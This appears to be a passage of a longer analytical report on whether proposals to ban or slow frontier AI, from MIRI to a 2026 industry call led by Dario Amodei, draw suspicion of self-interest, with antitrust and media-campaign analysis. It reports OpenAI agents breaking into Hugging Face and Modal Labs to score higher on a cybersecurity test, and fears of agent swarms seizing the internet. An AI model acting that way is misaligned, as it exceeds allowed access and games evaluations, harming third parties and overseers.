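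The critics called Yudkowsky reckless or absurd, but they did not accuse him of trying to sell anything. One LessWrong reader noticed the contrast with the pause letter, which many people on the technology forum Hacker News had suspected was a manoeuvre by companies losing the AI race. The reader thought a total ban made it clearer that Yudkowsky had no such aim. This is one person's impression, but it is what we would expect if people infer motives from what a proposer stands to gain.

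### The book and its reviewers

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares made the argument to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt. Reviewers criticised their judgement far more than their honesty. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) notes that Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* traces his influence on two readers of his Harry Potter fan fiction: Caroline Ellison, an executive in Sam Bankman-Fried's collapsed cryptocurrency business, and an activist whose extremist group faces accusations over several killings. This guilt by association has no bearing on whether a ban would work.

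Asterisk's review of the book says that Yudkowsky seems to regard other safety researchers as idiots whose projects have no chance of preventing disaster. Most of these researchers doubt that a single AI will suddenly become able to defeat all of humanity. They expect several competing systems to grow more capable over years, with many chances to catch them misbehaving. Colleagues who think the book shows contempt for their work may trust its authors less, whatever they think of a ban.

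Other reviewers focused on the reasoning. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, treats the thesis as unproven. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* says that the book never establishes that a capable AI must come to want things, and that AI safety deserves a better advocate. Transformer's *Book Review* says the book should be a wake-up call but is a chore to read. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* says the only question that matters is whether the central claim is correct.

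A few reviewers came closer to attacking the authors' motives. The magazine Arc says that they play down their transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to move beyond present human limits, to build a coalition against frontier AI. Émile Torres made a harsher version of the same charge. Neither accuses them of wanting money. Adam Becker's review in The Atlantic, which Karpf calls scathing in *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, was titled "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying". A useful idiot serves somebody else's interests without realising it, so the title insults the authors' intelligence and more or less implies that they aren't scheming.

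Reviewers wrote less about the book's plan than about its prediction, although Asterisk called the monitoring of chips draconian. This may be because the book focuses mostly on the danger.

### The draft agreement

Two months after the book, MIRI researchers published a plan that critics could examine clause by clause. Scher and colleagues would cap new training runs at 10²⁴ operations, less than was used to train some models already on the market. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that limit, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale.

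To verify compliance, states would first find existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity-use data, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and inspections. They would then track new chips, which is feasible because few companies make them. Finally, inspectors would check whether the chips in monitored facilities were running existing models or training new ones. These checks would at first require continuous physical access, though tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips might later allow fewer inspections.

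Limits on chips would not be enough, because better algorithms let developers get more from the same computation. The agreement would therefore also ban some machine learning research, as states already restrict research on nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher and colleagues want these bans to be as narrow as possible, but a scientist could still break the law by improving an algorithm. For this reason, they seem most likely to lose the goodwill of other AI researchers over the research bans.

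The text is much calmer than the TIME article, but states could still use force against a forbidden project. The coalition would also put economic pressure on countries reluctant to join. Besides the danger that governments would abuse their new powers, Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would give up the American lead in AI, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and impose costs on industry. They also admit that the political will for it does not yet exist, and suggest building up to it in stages.

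The design does not require anyone to trust MIRI, since the United States and China would each gather their own evidence. Scher and colleagues also reject a licensing regime or joint project run by experts, because they think nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. People who wanted to run the world's AI would be unlikely to argue that nobody is fit to do it. But the inspectors would still need technical advisers, and MIRI's staff would be obvious candidates.

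### Two charges that the field is undemocratic

Four years earlier, *Democratising Risk* (2021) had questioned the field's right to make such plans. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp wrote it as insiders, working at research centres in Oxford and Cambridge that studied threats to humanity's survival. They argued that a small, unrepresentative group dominated the field and shared a "techno-utopian approach", which combined transhumanism with the view that the vast number of possible future people matters more than almost anything else. Such a group may define catastrophe to include failing to reach a future that most people never asked for. It may also accept dangerous remedies, such as worldwide surveillance, because the stakes seem limitless. Cremer and Kemp wanted more varied scholarship and more democratic ways of deciding which risks to take.

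Cremer and Kemp also said they were pressed not to publish by people some of whom feared a loss of funding. This is their own account, but it concerns colleagues whose candour the field relies on. Their critique also bears on Soares's defence of pivotal acts. He is reassured that alignment researchers widely share certain values, while Cremer and Kemp would see that uniformity as a reason not to let those researchers decide.

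Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir and once donated to MIRI, came to a similar fear from the political right. In a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times, he described how the Antichrist might take over the world by talking constantly about catastrophe and promising peace and safety. He expected people to use AI, among other dangers, to justify a world government. The Washington Post later obtained recordings of private lectures in which Thiel said today's Antichrist would be a Luddite who wanted to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky.

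Thiel has a financial interest in the debate, since Palantir sells AI software to governments and armies. His argument is partly theological, and he gives little evidence that fear of AI is bringing a world government closer. But one can share his worry without accepting the theology, because an authority that can inspect every data centre and forbid some kinds of research would be powerful, and even sincere founders cannot guarantee how their successors will use that power.

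The thirty-word Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025, partly answers both charges. It requires "strong public buy-in" as well as scientific consensus before the prohibition can end, so experts could not lift the ban against the public's wishes even if they all agreed. This comes close to what Cremer and Kemp had asked for. But the Statement does not require public consent before governments impose the ban. It also does not specify who would measure consensus, how much buy-in is enough, or whether people in every country would have a say.

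The Statement is hard to dismiss as the project of one clique because its signatories share no faction. Besides Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, they include Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and Mike Mullen, formerly the highest-ranking US military officer. The poll released with the Statement also suggested that many Americans agreed with them. However, the Statement could attract such a range of people partly because it is so short. Scher and colleagues present their agreement as describing how the prohibition could work in practice, but signing the Statement did not mean endorsing inspectors, research bans or a council led by the US and China. Bannon, a fierce opponent of the Chinese government, might well reject such a council.

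### Whether a ban draws less suspicion

A ban seems to draw less suspicion of self-interest than a pivotal act. Critch objects to the pivotal act itself, because it would give one team power over everyone else and a reason to prepare in private. Under a ban, no team would have the technology. Critics of the TIME article and the book mostly treated the authors as wrong, arrogant or alarmist rather than self-interested. Opponents of licensing, by contrast, had quickly accused OpenAI and Anthropic of wanting to shut out competitors.

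The comparison is rough because a few hundred specialists argued about pivotal acts on internet forums, where accusing a colleague of bad faith is frowned upon, while the proposed ban reached newspapers and the White House. The reviewers also don't represent the public, and none of this evidence measures how much anyone's trust changed.

The ban's advocates also met resistance, even though they did not stand to gain commercially. Thiel does not claim that Yudkowsky would profit, and Vice's objection would be just as strong however good Yudkowsky's motives were. This fits Richard Ngo's prediction that people resist concentrated power whatever its advocates' motives. It also suggests that this distrust is harder to remove than distrust of financial motives, because a researcher can sell shares or leave a company but cannot propose an enforceable worldwide ban without saying what happens to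 a country that refuses.

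## The 2026 call by AI companies to slow down together

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 because he thought the leading AI companies were risking everyone's lives, and he probably gave up millions of dollars in shares by leaving. Four days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the whole industry to slow down. Amodei kept his job and shares but said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, so comparing the reactions to the two men gives some idea of how much a speaker's stake affects trust.

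### How the call came about

Employees of AI companies raised the idea of a slowdown before their executives did. In July, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Modal Labs, a cloud-computing company, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that OpenAI paused its model training. Altman later said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt.

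On 28 July employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which requested tools that would make a slowdown possible. A copy from that day lists 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that by the next day the list had passed 1,200 and included senior executives. Self-promotion is an unlikely motive for the anonymous signatories, because signing brings them no fame or influence.

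The statement would have shifted little power, because it asked only for preparation. Mowshowitz wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it should have been uncontroversial, since governments that did not prepare might be unable to coordinate later, or might have to do so by much worse means. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, responded to the request with a report making more than twenty recommendations. It wants the United States to use its talks with China to write joint guidelines and prepare ways of verifying compliance, but it also wants Congress to make sure that companies can build data centres in America.

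Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote in seven posts on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Two Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, including Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science. According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan.

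Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. Altman backed him the same day and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to admit outside evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Altman told his staff OpenAI was considering slowing down, and that the company had just delayed its Astra model to strengthen the safeguards. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) describes the response as a rare moment of agreement between the major companies, but notes that other forces were still pushing them to accelerate.

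### What Amodei asked for, and who would gain power

Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is the Hugging Face break-in. He fears that within six to twelve months, a similar swarm of agents that is more capable but no better behaved could take over the internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

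He saw little point in the pause that campaigners demanded in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compares research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that an extra year or two of research could now greatly reduce the risk. Companies would keep training models, but more slowly, and outsiders would confirm that they had taken enough time to make each one safe.

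Amodei's plan has three parts, and only the part on embedded evaluators binds Anthropic without anyone else's agreement. The company promised to give an outside team, such as METR, the access an employee has. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei asks governments to require the same of other frontier companies.

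Under what Amodei calls democratic coordination, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Anthropic cannot do this alone, and Amodei acknowledges that some agreements would need government support to be legal. For global coordination, the governments of the United States and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian states, to the extent that they could verify compliance.

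| Part of the plan | Who must act | Who would gain power | Who would lose power or have no say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic; governments, if other companies are to follow | The few organisations able to do the work, and whoever selects them | Other developers, if a law imposes Anthropic's model on them |
| Democratic coordination | The leading companies, with a government that permits their agreement | The companies in the talks, which would set the pace for everyone | Customers, smaller developers, and the public unless legislators set the limits |
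| Global coordination | The United States, other democracies and authoritarian states | Governments with strong AI industries, above all the American and Chinese | Countries outside the talks |

The evaluators would gain knowledge but little authority, because their duties do not include stopping a training run. Most of the power lies in democratic coordination, where a few companies would decide how fast a technology that affects everyone should develop.

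A limit on the rate of progress would also tend to protect whoever is ahead. Suppose the leading company is six months ahead of a rival and both agree to work at half speed. The rival will then need twelve months to reach the leader's present level. If both instead agreed to stop at that level, the rival could catch up in six months. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He probably meant to reassure companies and politicians who feared falling behind, but he also concedes that a company in front could slow down and keep its lead.

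### Why a joint slowdown might be illegal

Nicholas Felstead of the Center for Law & AI Risk had already explained the legal obstacle in June, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026). Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts weigh most such agreements case by case, but they usually condemn a deal to limit output without hearing any justification. A promise by rival companies to stop developing and releasing products looks very much like a deal to limit output.

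Felstead applies this to a scheme proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. A developer whose model failed a test for dangerous abilities would pause and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models until the developers had dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little legal risk because there is no agreement, but the companies have little reason to expect each other to stop. Signing a contract to pause raises the legal risk sharply. A plaintiff would use the same commitments, checks and penalties that make a slowdown credible to prove an illegal agreement.

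Safety might not be an adequate defence under antitrust law. An American society of engineers once argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the law's basic policy. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic AI risks, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

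On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claim that the companies coordinated to slow development, which could harm paying customers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs based their complaint on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need a waiver from competition law, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one.

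Public agreement between executives does not by itself prove a contract. Altman's promise to admit evaluators, for example, could be a decision OpenAI made alone, which Felstead would consider fairly safe. The suit does show that executives who explain openly how they want to cooperate give plaintiffs evidence, a drawback of candour that neither Richard Ngo nor Nate Soares discussed. But we can infer very little from four plaintiffs about what millions of other subscribers think.

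The companies' request for legal protection drew harsher criticism than their request for time. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption from competition law. By "moat-digging", the administration meant that the companies were trying to keep rivals out. The Associated Press described Amodei's request as a narrow waiver for safety talks. The scope of the exemption matters because a waiver that let companies compare test results would give them much less power than one that let them jointly decide when to release new models.

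Hanley and Rao call the request a ruse and see their own structure for safety talks as a stopgap "until real leadership arrives in Washington". But there is a case against a broad exemption even if the companies are sincere, because it would free them from a check that courts now provide, and their successors might use it to fix prices or delay a competitor.

Felstead doesn't accuse the companies of deceit and welcomes Anthropic's call for a slowdown, but he too opposes a general antitrust exemption. He would prefer regulators to publish guidance on which kinds of cooperation courts should judge on their merits, or Congress to pass a law requiring developers to stop at specified levels of ability. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, surveyed antitrust experts on the question. Its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most respondents opposed a formal exemption but welcomed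 guidance. Courts could still strike down an abusive agreement under guidance, and elected representatives would set the terms of a law. Either approach would leave the companies with less power than an exemption would, and should be easier for a suspicious public to accept.

### The accord at the White House

President Trump instead offered the companies a voluntary accord on what he calls "super intelligence", which he and the heads of six AI companies signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord covered internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the president planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety and supported building data centres rapidly, despite local opposition.

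Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord left each company in charge of its own conduct and set no common pace. It concentrated less power than democratic coordination would have, but mainly because it restrained the companies so little. Amodei later treated the accord as support for his position, since it encouraged steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

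### Karpf's objection

Dave Karpf would rather have the government force the companies to slow down. He thinks Amodei is sincere, unlike Altman or Musk. But he believes Amodei's concern comes second to Anthropic's business, because Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public.

Karpf's most detailed criticism is of the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors matter only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators paid that much by people with a stake in Anthropic would hardly be independent, he argues, while those paid a fifth of it would eventually apply for a job at the company they were supposed to watch. He thinks the arrangement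 resembles Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after years of fraudulent accounts.

The government could remedy some of these problems by charging developers a fee, paying the evaluators itself and forbidding them to join a company soon after inspecting it. Anthropic's June proposal, in which the government might assign evaluators at random, would also help. But these remedies all involve the state, which Karpf says is missing. Until a law exists, Anthropic can withdraw the access it has granted.

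*Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) proposes strictly enforced liability rules instead of a joint slowdown. Karpf argues that companies would slow down on their own to avoid ruinous fines if they had to pay whenever their products hacked a website. This would need no exemption and would give rival companies no joint power. It should work well for harms that somebody can trace and put a price on, such as the Hugging Face break-in. It would work much worse against a catastrophe, because a company cannot pay damages larger than it is worth, and nobody could collect a fine after human extinction. People who mainly fear extinction therefore have a reason to want limits in advance, but this does not justify letting Anthropic write them.

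Karpf also says that nobody can read Amodei's essay neutrally. Readers who already consider Amodei responsible will see responsible leadership, and those who consider him a huckster will see more huckstering. If Karpf is right, the essay itself changed few people's trust in Amodei.

### Whether Alexander answers it

In mid-October, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defended the people giving the warnings. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) responds to commentators who claimed that companies talk about extinction to raise their share price, distract from present harms or get regulators to ban their rivals. Alexander calls all these stories clearly false and gives three reasons.

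One of Alexander's arguments is that experts without ties to the big companies are just as worried. He cites the 2024 AI Impacts survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics by his account. More than half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. He adds that Yoshua Bengio, who shares these fears, was not affiliated with a major AI company, whereas Yann LeCun, who doesn't share them, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. The survey shows that people who aren't paid by Anthropic can find the danger plausible, though it doesn't show that academics are exactly as worried as company staff.

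Alexander also argues that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. In a 2013 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, when he did not work in technology, Amodei discussed the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race and hoped that organisations could cooperate. He hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. That proposal resembles Amodei's 2026 plan, which is strong evidence that he did not invent the plan to protect Anthropic's lead.

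In the same story, Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, did not see how a coalition would help the company beat its competitors and kept returning to how it could raise money and win. Brockman may have changed his mind by 2026, when he proposed limits on AI. But Hedley's account suggests that he was not giving the same warnings all along, so a defence of Amodei based on Amodei's own history does not necessarily apply to everyone who agreed with him.

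Alexander also argues that such a plot would be incredibly dumb. What happened in 2026 partly supports him. Anthropic and OpenAI's call for a slowdown brought them a lawsuit and an accusation of moat-digging from the government, but no exemption. This makes a plot less likely but does not rule one out, since companies sometimes adopt foolish strategies.

None of this rebuts Karpf, who already grants that Amodei is sincere and doesn't allege a plot. Independent experts' agreement that the danger is real doesn't show that Anthropic should help set the pace. Anthropic is about to sell shares, so Amodei will have investors to satisfy however early he began to worry. If anything, the early history makes Karpf's argument more interesting, because Amodei has wanted AI organisations to cooperate since at least 2017 and now runs a company that could lose a great deal from some forms of cooperation.

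Alexander's evidence is still useful against the view that the warnings are only advertising. Rod Trent, a blogger, took that view three days after Amodei's essay, when he wrote that "existential risk" was Anthropic's marketing. He argues in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) that the word "frontier" works like a moat.

Karpf's objection would be much weaker if Congress set the pace. Amodei moved in that direction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, by outlining a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace frontier development. He said that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and was taking other steps voluntarily. He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believed authoritarian states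 must not build powerful AI first.

Amodei also wants Anthropic to stay near the front because he believes a company can better encourage others to adopt safer practices by example when it leads, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. An executive who cared only about profit would also try to lead, which is the difficulty Ngo described in 2024. Outsiders would learn more about Amodei's motives if Anthropic gave up its lead when safety required it. Amodei says the company has at times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission.

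Safety advocates also criticized the sequel. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) was frustrated that Amodei asserted, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Someone who doubts this will want stricter limits than Amodei does, and may trust him less for sounding confident.

### Rival limits, and a quarrel about human control

Altman and Brockman published their own plan on the same day as Amodei's sequel. They proposed that companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick. The idea came from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The Next Web described the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

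Limits of this kind would mostly stop companies at a set level rather than slow their progress, so companies behind the leader could catch up while it waited for permission to continue. In September, Karpf thought Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI. Each company's plan may therefore have suited its own position in the race, though both could also have chosen their plans in good faith. Whoever judged the safeguards would hold most of the power, because they could keep every company below the limit.

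Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures on perplexity and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected it to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Such training can make a model much more capable without making it better at predicting text. Kaplan works for OpenAI's main rival, but outsiders can test his objections without trusting him, and can start with some of the material he published.

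A few days before these exchanges, an Axios report had raised doubts about where Anthropic's people thought AI development should lead. *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decisions over to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, both spoke in favor of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

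Anthropic answered that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

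The opinions of some employees are not company policy, and Altman and Wang had commercial reasons to present themselves as defenders of humanity. Amodei's distinction is sensible, but many cases fall between driving a car and governing a country, such as an AI that decides who gets a hospital bed. The quarrel matters here because someone could trust Anthropic to slow down honestly and still refuse it authority, for fear of how it would eventually use that authority. A company does not remove that fear by saying it is sincere, but a law that reserved certain decisions for people might.

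### Coxon and the executives

In *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a software blogger counted 169 million views for Coxon's posts by 13 September, 28 times as many as for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024. Colleagues called Coxon's account broadly accurate. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, noting that the people building the technology admitted it could threaten humanity. Coxon's years in the industry made the warning more believable to Sanders, presumably because he was speaking against the companies that had paid him.

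Amodei and Altman also got quick support, but much of it came from other heads of AI companies, whose agreement doesn't reassure anyone who suspects a cartel. Within a week they also faced Karpf's article, Trent's accusation and the subscribers' suit. We would expect this difference if people judge motives by what a speaker stands to gain. Alexander uses Coxon's lost shares to defend the whole field, but giving them up is evidence of Coxon's own sincerity. It doesn't support the executives he left, since he resigned to say that their companies were acting irresponsibly.

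Coxon and Amodei differed in more than money. Coxon made an accusation, while Amodei presented a plan that needed a waiver and would have given his company a part in setting everyone's pace. Reporters also tend to like whistleblowers. Views measure attention, so the 169 million include views by people who thought Coxon was wrong. Polls that autumn found deep distrust of AI executives, but none compared them with Coxon.

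Even Coxon's resignation did not convince everybody. He had to insist that his fears were not a "marketing stunt", and Trent listed the resignation among the events that made him suspicious of the timing of Amodei's essay. Readers who already believed that Anthropic used talk of extinction as marketing could treat Coxon's departure as part of the campaign, even though he was telling the world not to trust the company.

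## Who spreads the charge of a power grab: analyses of news and social media

Two days after Coxon resigned, and two days before Amodei called for a slowdown, Stauffer wrote on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection that the doomsday warnings coincided with a push for new regulations (*Real Threat or PR Stunt?*, 2026). The Daily Wire, another conservative outlet, attacked Coxon at about the same time in an article arguing that only a few people benefit from AI hysteria. Such quick reactions could mean that many people independently disliked what they heard, or that a few organised groups had prepared a response.

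### Johnston's study of the backlash

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), Tyler Johnston tried to find out which explanation was right. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 Twitter posts and identify dozens of accounts spreading a hostile story about AI safety. According to that story, the people who warn about AI are running a paid influence campaign to promote left-wing or globalist causes, or to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic.

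He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack and counted how often each appeared. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising the evaluator METR, and arguing that existing liability law could take the place of regulation. People had long made versions of these arguments, but all nine became much more frequent straight after Coxon's resignation. Johnston thinks METR became a target because Amodei's essay suggested it as an outside evaluator.

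Johnston traced much of the posting to an overlapping group of accounts with ties to the AI industry or the White House:

- Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, two political groups affiliated with the industry
- Alliance for the Future, which opposes regulation and does not disclose its donors
- Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that funds some of this political work
- the White House itself
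- the All-In podcast, which has ties to both the White House and Innovation Council Action.

The White House reposted a Pentagon account's message that America wants "Americanism, not effective altruism". Around the same time, President Trump wrote that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX". Forlini reports that critics called the administration's attacks a distraction from growing public concern about AI.

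Johnston knew of no industry ties behind some of the busiest hostile accounts, including those of Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, the self-described "Health Ranger". This group also includes a few people on the left, such as Jim Stewartson, who dismiss the fears as industry hype. Johnston found several other commentators whose links to the industry were uncertain.

### How far the study can be trusted

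Johnston is not a neutral observer, since he runs the Midas Project, a watchdog that OpenAI has subpoenaed. He told the Future of Life Institute's podcast that it applies the tactics of animal-rights campaigners to AI companies. Model Republic, which published his study, shares the Midas Project's social media accounts. He was already discussing industry "astroturfing" (paid campaigning that poses as a popular movement) in an interview with Nonzero (2026) in June 2026, three months before the backlash, so he had a theory before he had these data. He concedes that many well-funded groups are also promoting the fear of AI and deserve scepticism too.

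The larger problem is how he chose the accounts. He looked for people who were promoting the hostile story, so the study can show when they posted and whom they were connected to, but not how many people agreed with them. Even if forty accounts wrote most of the posts he collected, and half of those accounts had industry ties, we would learn nothing about the millions of people who read the posts, or about those who distrusted the companies but never posted. A random sample of users who mentioned Coxon would be a much better guide to opinion.

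The rise in attacks is also hard to interpret because people were talking about AI much more that week. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research suggesting that AI's prominence with the public grew more in a week than in the whole previous year. An account that usually writes 100 posts about AI, 20 of them hostile to safety advocates, might write 500 in such a week, 100 of them hostile. Its attacks would have risen fivefold while their share stayed at 20%. To distinguish a campaign from a general rise in interest, researchers would need to compare the attacks with everything else the same accounts posted about AI.

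Some of the categories are also too broad. A person can think liability law is enough without accusing anyone. Karpf wants strict liability because he thinks AI companies are dangerous, which is nearly the opposite of the industry's position.

Finally, a tie to the industry doesn't prove that anyone gave instructions. Investors in AI start-ups have their own reasons to dislike regulation and may post about it unprompted. Proving a coordinated campaign would require further evidence, such as payments or shared scripts.

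### Evidence of payment

In November, Model Republic published Philip Dowdell's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, which identified over 80 influencers on X who had likely been paid, over more than a year, to promote articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. Some of these articles attacked "AI doomers".

Dowdell traced the links and found that they sent readers through a tracking address, too briefly to notice, before they reached an article. He connected that address to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays influencers per click or sign-up, partly because many of the links led to pages whose URLs named the firm as the source of the traffic. He identified at least two dozen campaigns about AI, only three of which promoted articles that took a cautious view. Urban Legend declined to comment.

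One post, disclosed as an advertisement, mentioned Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. Other campaigns promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, the senior policy adviser of Innovation Council Action, which Dowdell links to David Sacks. The tracking links are much better evidence of organisation than a rise in hostile posts, because they show what the influencers were promoting and suggest that somebody paid for it. But most of Urban Legend's work had nothing to do with AI, and the most common themes in its AI campaigns were that Anthropic and OpenAI were "woke" and that the administration was right about selling chips to China. Dowdell did not show that anybody paid for the posts that followed Coxon's resignation.

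### Money on the other side

The accusers tell a similar story about safety advocates, and parts of it are true. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was helping to fund AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics feared the fellows would shift attention from AI's present harms to rules such as licensing, which might benefit leading companies with ties to the foundation. Horizon denied pushing a policy agenda. Two months later Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other companies were supporting a different set of AI fellows in Congress through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

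Neither programme amounts to a seizure of power, because elected members still decide how to vote. But a fellow who drafts questions for a hearing influences the agenda, and most of the experts Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed worried about companies having that kind of influence. It would be inconsistent to worry about it only when it comes from donors one dislikes.

By November 2025 the accusation had grown. According to Fortune (2025), Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective-altruist billionaires. He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had documented hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a moratorium and argued that a small circle of donors supplied much of their money. Her research supports the claim about funding but doesn't show that the donors created the public's distrust, which polls also find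 among people who have probably never heard of these groups.

Safety advocates plan their publicity. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a gathering in the San Francisco Bay Area, reported in April, where a panel discussed how to persuade ordinary people that rogue AI could wipe out humankind. Advocates also spend heavily on elections. By the third quarter of 2026, according to Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026), the political committees that favour AI safety had become a major source of campaign money. Their rival Leading the Future, which began with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and the investor Ron Conway, reported no new donations that quarter.

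In late October, Wang's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (2026), an article in the student-run Stanford Review, alleged that a network of political committees, charities and research groups had planned a campaign to win public support for a compulsory slowdown. Johnston makes nearly the same accusation against the other side. Both sides have organisations and donors, as well as people who would say the same things without being paid.

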